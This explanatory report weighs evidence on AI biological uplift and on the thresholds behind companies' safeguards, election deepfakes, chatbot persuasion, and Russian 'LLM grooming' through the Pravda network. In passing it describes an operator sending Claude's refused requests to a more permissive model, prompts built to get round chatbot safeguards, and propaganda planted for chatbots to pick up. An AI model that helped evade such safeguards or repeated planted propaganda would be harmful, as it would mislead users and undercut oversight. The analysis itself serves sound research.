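Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Members with graduate training ran the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with partial training are better able to notice bad advice, which many of the trial's novices failed to do, and may need help with only one or two steps. Novices still matter because there are vastly more of them, so the number of potential attackers would grow most if AI made them competent. A result for one group can't be assumed to hold for the other. METR, one of whose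 researchers helped lead the trial, wants studies of experts too, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success at original research is harder to define.

Finally, the trial used harmless stand-ins for an attack, known as proxy tasks, because researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. These tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and had no strong motive to succeed. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. The forecasters thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate with the ability to construct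 an influenza virus. This is a reason to take the proxy tasks seriously, although it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

METR proposes running trials like this about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to finish in 2026, but they predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis. They also said that if 25 per cent finished with AI and 5 per cent without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A second trial with 153 people would very probably detect a gap that wide, but would probably miss a rise from 6 to 12 per cent.

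## Biological safeguards adopted before any recorded attack

AI companies had to choose their biological safeguards before anyone had finished a large laboratory trial. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, there was no public record of an AI-assisted biological attack, and the evidence on how much AI helps novices came from small pilots and tests on paper. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. Such a precaution can be wise even if the model is not dangerous, but people can easily mistake it for proof of danger.

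### "Not yet determined"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger protections for models that reach them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the requirement also covers models that the company has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. If testing cannot establish whether a model has reached a threshold, the policy therefore requires the same protections as if it had.

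Opus 4 was in the third group. Anthropic gave it the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), partly as a precaution and partly to practice using them before they became necessary. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests put the model below the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the worry was that the model could help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon than they could alone. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, adding that it was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule out the risk.

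The main protection was a set of classifiers, automated filters that check requests and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed them at long sequences of help that go beyond what people could manage without a language model, rather than trying to block every individual fact.

Anthropic's *System card* for Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, drew on uplift trials about acquiring a biological weapon, probing by experts, and several tests of biological knowledge, all of which provide evidence of capability. The phrase "cannot rule out" also partly reflects the limits of the tests, since small trials can rarely rule out meaningful help from a model, and even the 153-person laboratory trial did not.

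### From "unclear" to "treated as capable"

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to make a new one.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as having them. Some of the doubt about those earlier decisions therefore applies to this one too, and readers may mistake the repeated label for repeated confirmation. Anthropic's summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, said it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. The case for this treatment has probably become stronger since Opus 4, because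 newer models give better advice, but nobody has shown the effect of that advice in a laboratory.

Secondhand accounts can easily omit this doubt. In the system card for Mythos 5, an earlier version, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic as stating that the model "meets" the threshold.

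In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These judgments are consistent only because CB-2 requires more than significant help. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, Anthropic had recently reworded the threshold. The old version was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but under the old wording it would have been harder to conclude that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold.

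The evidence for the later CB-2 decisions came largely from experts who probed the models for weaknesses. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise failed to notice. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, noted that the earlier decision on that model also depended mostly on human testing of this kind. Experts can notice failures of judgement that a multiple-choice test would miss, but their sessions are slow and outsiders can't easily repeat them.

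In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Despite its judgement, Anthropic gives the public the model as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic began this stricter treatment with Fable 5, so it has restricted models for months without finding that they reach the higher CB-2 threshold.

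### How much help is "significant"?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar threshold, called "High". It covers models that give novices meaningful counterfactual assistance in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The attackers and weapons are much the same as in CB-1, but OpenAI fixed the baseline at 2021. Help that older chatbots could already give therefore still counts, and a new model can't be judged below the threshold merely because it adds little to last year's. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it too applied the stronger safeguards while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

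Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" has a numerical threshold. If 5 per cent of novices could complete a task without AI, a company might call an increase to 7 per cent with AI significant, or it might wait until the figure reached 25 per cent.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same vagueness across the industry. They scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

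Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. But where a company doesn't state a numerical risk tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether it has found a model safe or has become willing to accept more risk.

### Five projects and no known weapon

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes five biological cases. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. All five cases involved working scientists whose research was dual-use, meaning it could serve medicine or weapons.

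| Research | What the user wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Help with a grant application | Blocked the request, but Claude later edited research documents |
| Bird flu | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work on weaker models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Did not block it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
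| Animal venoms | A database and a system for designing new molecules | Let most of the work through |
| Toxins | Computer redesign and progress reports | Let most of the work through |

The last two results were intentional. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines. Claude helped with the smallpox-family project because its focus was on weakening a virus.

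Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether the chikungunya work was meant for a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Attempted misuse requires a harmful aim, so Anthropic has not shown that any of the five cases was attempted misuse, although it lists them under "biological misuse" in its report. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service.

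Hiding one's location is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because anyone in those countries has to do it to use Claude, including a scientist working on a vaccine. It is more troubling that the chikungunya research was to take place at a military institute, and that the toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports. But armies also pay for vaccine research, and governments keep ordinary projects secret.

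Anthropic argues that the people running a capable weapons programme would disguise it as medical or defensive research, and may not tell their scientists its real purpose. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed thousands of people, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. This is a good reason not to clear a project merely because it looks innocent, but looking innocent isn't a sign of guilt either, since real medical research does too.

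Even less is known about outcomes. Anthropic inferred that the bird flu group probably had physical samples of the virus, but it judged the project to be at a very early stage and described Claude's help as limited and mainly clerical. It reported no weapon, release or illness in any of the five cases. It described the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls to do dual-use work, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

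The report also gives a partial baseline for the five cases. Anthropic's investigators found roughly 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not say how many were worrying, and the figure doesn't cover users elsewhere, but it suggests that the five cases were selected from the more alarming activity.

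### "Used to develop" and "blocked"

Some headlines overstated what Anthropic had reported, and others understated it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* opens by stating that scientific researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons". This describes research that could support a weapon as work on one, and attributes to the researchers an intent that Anthropic had declined to assert.

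*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO, was too reassuring about the safeguards. According to the story, Anthropic had blocked efforts by "bad actors", including research that could have led to biological weapons. Its only detailed biological example was the chikungunya request, which the classifier did block. In three of the other four cases, most or all of the work went through before Anthropic banned anyone.

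Anthropic's statement that it had "disrupted" the activity in every case encouraged this reading. In the chikungunya case, it banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator of the platform behind them was back within days. The operator also built a system to send another company's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is the same every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through a decade without one is then

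(1 − yearly probability)¹⁰

For a yearly probability of 1 per cent, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

| Yearly probability | Chance of ten years without an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 20% | 11% |

A decade without an attack is thus good evidence against a yearly risk of 20 per cent, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely should end the decade giving the higher figure a 48 per cent chance instead of 50. If an attack would kill a million people, the difference between the two risks is 9,000 expected deaths a year.

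If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent a year, it would take about 300 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The record of AI is much shorter, since ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but models have improved enormously, so the early years are even weaker evidence of the risk today.

This does not show that 1 per cent is the right figure. A decade without an attack is almost certain if the true figure is one in a million, so anyone who believes the risk is higher needs other evidence.

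### Who has to prove what

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require before acting on AI risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and want governments to begin with rules that make AI companies produce and share evidence.

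Stelling and colleagues add that aviation became safe by learning from accidents, a method that fails if the first accident is irreversible or global in scale. On this view, evidence of capability has to be enough to justify safeguards, because only a catastrophe would provide better evidence.

Critics of these safeguards focus on marginal risk. A model that answers hard virology questions contributes to an attack only if a malicious person uses it, gets help that other sources would not have given, succeeds in the laboratory and manages to release the result. An estimate of the probability that all this happens can be little more than a guess. If there are five steps, putting each at 30 per cent instead of 10 makes the final probability 243 times as high. The critics object to restricting useful research on the basis of such estimates, particularly when the drawbacks of restriction are certain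 and immediate.

When Fable 5's filters flagged a biology question, the system switched the user to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in testing, with the greatest benefit for everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic described the change as a large reduction in false alarms, which implies that the original filters had obstructed many harmless users. The percentage doesn't show how many users were affected or whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

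The September cases partly support both sides. One operator sent refused requests to another company's model, which shows that one developer's safeguard can move the work elsewhere, as critics concerned with marginal risk would expect. The bird flu researcher spent weeks with Anthropic's weaker models and apparently got less help as a result, but Anthropic could not see whether that researcher also used a competitor's models.

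Different safeguards need different standards of proof, though both sides sometimes argue as if one standard had to cover them all. The ASL-3 filters were narrow, and Anthropic could remove them if it was wrong, so "cannot rule out" was a sufficient reason to adopt them. Restrictions on dual-use biology affect far more legitimate work and need better evidence, such as a trial showing that current models help people with partial training. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on whether a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. That would let companies strengthen safeguards gradually and test something more specific than whether a model's help is "significant".

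## Election deepfakes and persuasion by chatbots

Unlike AI-assisted biological attacks, of which there is no public record, the use of AI in elections has been recorded many times. Its harm is hard to observe because ballots are secret and voters often can't say what changed their minds. Analysts have instead counted deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video, usually of real people), counted views, or measured opinions in experiments, but these methods don't measure votes.

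### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying the risk. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned that deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud could flood the 2024 American presidential campaign, which was supposed to be the "first AI election".

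Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked these warnings against every case that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

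Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, by hiring voice actors, video editors or Photoshop experts. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars. Even at $500 each, all 39 would have cost less than $20,000, which is very little for a national campaign.

This is good evidence that the deceivers could have done the same without AI, but some of them might not have made the effort. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

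The list of 78 also has gaps, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started earlier. Both lists depend on someone noticing a fake and reporting it, so they probably miss the most convincing fakes and those that circulated only in private messages.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reviewed the elections as the year went on. In May it reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections (17 per cent). According to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024), the 112 included elections that were still to come in 2024. There had been little time for interference in those elections to appear, so the percentage was probably too low. TechInformed omitted this detail and described all 112 as elections "since January 2023".

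A later review covered the British, French and European Parliament elections of that summer. The headline of IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) is accurate, but the article opens with the stronger claim that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the results. If AI had moved ten per cent of voters, the results would probably have differed noticeably from the polls. But polls often miss by two or three points, so a one-point effect could easily go undetected.

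In November the Alan Turing Institute found far more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than in earlier elections, though the volume was "still relatively moderate" (Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, 2024). Sam Stockwell, the lead author, said the lack of evidence that AI had changed a result should reassure people but not make them complacent (National Technology News, *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*). His article *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes the institute's call for a law requiring social media platforms to share data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Without such data, researchers have to rely largely on what becomes public.

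### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording. He also had the calls display the phone number of a prominent local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden.

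| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Calls Kramer first asked about | about 25,000 |
| Calls the phone company started | 9,581 |
| People Kramer later said he had targeted | 5,000 |
| Calls the regulator verified | 3,000 |
| Requests to be taken off the list, known by the next day | about 12 |
| Complaints to state officials, known by the next day | about 6 |
| People who stayed at home because of the call | unknown |

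The last two counts before the unknown come from Good Morning America's *Fake Biden robocall*, and the others from the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). The FCC, which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled it because the offence was so serious. The fine is therefore not an estimate of damage, and it covers only part of the campaign. The count of 9,581 doesn't measure how many people were reached, since some calls may have gone unanswered and others went to voicemail.

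Nobody seems to have measured the effect on turnout. American voter records show who voted, though not for whom, so an investigator with Kramer's list could compare turnout among the people on it with turnout among an equal number of similar Democrats whom Kramer didn't call. If each group had 9,581 people and about half of them voted, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 1.4 percentage points, so the comparison probably wouldn't detect a one-point drop, or about 96 votes. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won through write-in votes.

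Kramer's robocall caused some realized harm even if it kept nobody from voting. The Democrat whose number he used got a stream of calls from confused voters, and spent that evening and all of the next day correcting the message. AI's share of the harm is harder to establish. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have made the recording about as easily, and faking the caller's number required no AI.

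The legal outcomes don't settle whether the robocalls had an effect either. The FCC had to show Kramer's intent to defraud or cause harm, "not a successful result". In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

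A federal court reached a different result in a civil case five months later. In its *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire approved a recommendation that nobody had objected to. The League of Women Voters, which brought the case with three voters, said Kramer had never appeared in court. The judge awarded each of those voters $7,500 and banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Kramer has refused to pay the FCC's fine. The League said his calls had left thousands of voters "vulnerable to forgoing their right to vote", which is a statement about exposure.

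### What a million views can mean

View counts, which news stories often use to measure a deepfake's importance, can overstate how many people it persuades, because people tend to seek out political material they already agree with. The Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament that people who viewed deepfakes in 2024 often already agreed with their politics, so the fakes reinforced divisions rather than swaying undecided voters. Kapoor and Narayanan expect extra misinformation to reach mainly a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of it.

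Suppose a fake video gets 5 million views from 1 million people, and 900,000 of them already oppose the politician it attacks. That leaves 100,000 people who might change their minds. If the video persuades 1 per cent of them, it changes 1,000 votes, spread across the country.

The video's view count should also be compared with the total number of posts people see. If 100 million adults each see 100 posts a day, they see 300 billion in a month, and the video's 5 million views are less than 0.002 per cent of that total. This share indicates how much attention the video got, but not how much influence it had, since one shocking clip may matter more than a thousand ordinary posts. A partisan who learns nothing new from a fake may still become angrier or more likely to vote. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a researcher named Schiff said that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring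 up partisan hostility in 2024.

### Two experiments with chatbots

Randomised experiments can measure persuasion, which view counts can't. Two large studies of political chatbots appeared in December 2025. The *Science* study is available as a preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Waldron (2026) describes the *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

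| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76,977 in Britain | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland |
| Subject | 707 political issues | Candidates in a national election |
| Random assignment | A persuasive chat or none | A chatbot for one side or the other |
| Shift on a 100-point scale | 9.4 points on average | Among opponents, 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump, about 10 in Canada and Poland |
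| Remaining after a month | 36–42% | About a third in the US |

In the British study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a chatbot for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Lin and colleagues had two groups talk to chatbots that supported opposing candidates. A simple comparison of those groups would combine the effects of both chatbots, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

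A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped more, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Many of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opponents by about 26 points, with nearly 30 per cent of the chatbot's claims inaccurate. In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries.

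The chatbots do not seem to have persuaded people by lying to them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims. Changing someone's mind with accurate arguments is ordinary politics, so a study of persuasion needs to show deception or some other wrong before its results count as evidence of misuse.

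### From points to votes

A four-point shift could mean that everyone moved from 10 to 14 on the scale and still intended to vote as before, so it does not show how many voters changed sides. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention.

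Even a changed intention is some way from a changed vote. Suppose a campaign wants to win over 1 million of its opponent's supporters, and 2 per cent of them agree to a full conversation with its chatbot. If the American results apply and every change is in the campaign's favour, then

1,000,000 × 2% = 20,000 conversations

20,000 × 1/25 = 800 changed intentions

800 × 1/3 ≈ 270 still changed after a month

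The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the last step assumes that intentions fade as fast as attitudes. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so 270 switches would change the margin by about 540 votes, which could decide a very close race. The campaign would gain more by holding the conversations in the final week, before the effect faded, but its opponent could do the same.

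The weakest point is probably how many people would willingly take part. Rand called getting people to engage a high bar, because chatbots can persuade only those who do. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. Their participants were paid, but could stop after two turns without losing the fee. Conversations still averaged seven turns, though people who sign up for surveys may be unusually patient.

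Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The findings of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggest that a campaign's chatbot might be less persuasive if voters saw it as biased. A chatbot that hid its purpose might avoid this problem.

As a rough comparison, the 3.9-point American effect was about four times that of political advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both experiments, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. Multiplying the two figures would be wrong because advertisements reach people who never asked to see them, while a chatbot needs their cooperation.

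No study seems to have tracked how people voted after talking with a chatbot. Individual votes are secret, but a campaign could measure the effect by offering its chatbot in randomly chosen districts and comparing the official results there with those elsewhere. Some campaigns may already have the technology to do this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that some use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. It also found that AI beat elite debaters at changing attitudes, so a campaign could not necessarily get the same effect by hiring better people.

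### The sceptics and what their measures miss

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and colleagues argued early on that fears about AI and misinformation were exaggerated. Their argument, like Kapoor and Narayanan's, is largely that propagandists are limited more by finding an audience than by making fakes, since people could already make convincing fakes cheaply. The 2024 campaign fits this well. According to PolitiFact, the security expert Bruce Schneier said AI had not driven two of the major falsehoods of the campaign's final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to hurricanes.

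*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the small number of deceptive deepfakes. Influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to reduce their legal and reputational risks. If those risks deterred them from deception, a change in law or custom could lead to many more deceptive deepfakes, even with the same technology.

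The sceptics' measures also work better for some harms than others. National results are little help in judging whether a fake affected a town council election, where a few dozen votes can be decisive and there may be no local reporter to expose it. They don't measure harm to candidates either. The Turing Institute warned in its first review of harassment through deepfakes, which harms candidates whether or not it changes any votes.

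Loss of trust is harder still to measure. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that deepfakes create a "liar's dividend", meaning politicians can dismiss real but embarrassing recordings as AI fakes. A list of deepfakes would omit such a case because the recording is genuine. Surveys could track whether trust in real footage has fallen, but it would be hard to separate AI's effect from other causes.

None of this shows that the missing harm is large. That claim would need separate evidence, such as a survey of candidates or a study of local races.

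### The midterms of 2026

AI had become much more common in campaigning by the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to People's Daily's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought its figure was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect.

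Better detection can't easily explain an increase of more than 2,700 times. But the article, by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, opens with the claim that "AI-driven disinformation is flooding voters' feeds", and the figures don't show that because they count advertisements that use AI, whether or not they deceive anyone. The dollar figure is also a poor measure of what AI added, since without AI, campaigns would presumably have spent much of the money on conventional advertisements.

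Some of the advertisements were clearly meant to damage an opponent. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) discusses a deepfake in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico, and experts' worry that voters would start to doubt real footage too. These examples weaken any argument that deceptive use would stay rare. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that better technology would not make such disinformation more effective, which can't be tested with spending figures.

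*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group, before the vote. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, and some would still produce fake election images. These findings are about capability. As an example of real use, Ahmed describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, which OpenAI stopped. Legitimate outlets had published some of the material, which supports the concern about undetected use, but publication is little evidence of how many people read or believed it.

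A month after the midterms, no systematic review of AI's effect on them seems to have appeared. Researchers can still study the advertisements by showing randomly chosen people either an AI-made attack or a conventional version with the same message. If both versions changed opinions equally, AI would have made the attack cheaper without making it more persuasive.

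## The Pravda network and other influence operations

An influence operation covertly tries to shape opinion, usually by hiding who is behind a message. Its operators may use AI to write articles and run fake accounts, as an Iranian group did before OpenAI stopped its fabricated news stories. They may also try to get propaganda into chatbots' answers to other users. Researchers most often suspect the Pravda network of doing this. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages.

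The Pravda network started in April 2022, and the French agency Viginum has traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. It copies material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Russian influencers, and writes nothing itself. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them; one of the network's English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and its accounts on X averaged 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

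Grooming could work in two ways. A developer might collect the articles as training data, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question. Chatbots often link to the pages they find, but the influence of training data is much harder to trace.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made the claim famous with *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It wrote that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". In its own test, the chatbots cited 92 of them, or about one in 39,000.

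### One answer in three, or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three types of prompt for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a request for the facts, the "leading" prompt was worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" prompt was designed to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in 151 of the 450 answers (33.55 per cent), debunked it in 217 and did neither in 82.

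NewsGuard did not publish a separate rate for each style, and very different results would give the same average, as these invented figures show.

| Prompt style | Possible result A | Possible result B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 5% | 30% |
| Leading | 35% | 33% |
| Malign | 60% | 37% |
| Average | 33% | 33% |

Someone who wants the facts would get a false answer one time in 20 under A and almost one time in three under B. The malign prompts are also a different kind of evidence, because a person who asks for a false article and gets one can use it to mislead others but hasn't been misled.

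The audit is even weaker evidence of where the false answers came from. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those answers debunked the stories, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so counting links understates the network's influence. But the same claims appear on the sites that the network copies, so the chatbots could have picked them up there instead.

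Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). On 22 April 2025 they asked each of four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited the Pravda network. Only four of the 34 used the citation to support the false claim.

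| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing the network |
|---|---|---|
| Three on well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Reliable outlets have responded many times to well-known claims, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Few have written about the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues call such a gap a data void, and think that chatbots cite the Pravda network in these cases because a search turns up little else.

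Wording probably explains part of the difference between the audits. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and asked for a yes or no answer. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. NewsGuard had publicised all five of the borrowed claims almost seven weeks before the second audit, which gave the companies time to correct those answers.

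The lower figure has its own weaknesses. The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so a different 13 could easily have produced a different rate. Data voids also don't rule out grooming, because a planted story is most likely to surface where nobody else has covered the subject. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies everything instead of concentrating on obscure topics, though they accept that they can't exclude deliberate targeting. Fourteen of the 21 false answers in their audit came from Google's Gemini, which never cited the network. Those answers could come from training data or be ordinary mistakes, and the audit can't show which.

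### The audits that followed

Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources in 300 answers about the war in Ukraine. They appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to malicious ones. NewsGuard's audit lacks this breakdown by type of question, but an answer that cites these sources does not necessarily repeat a false claim. Only two of the links went to the Pravda network.

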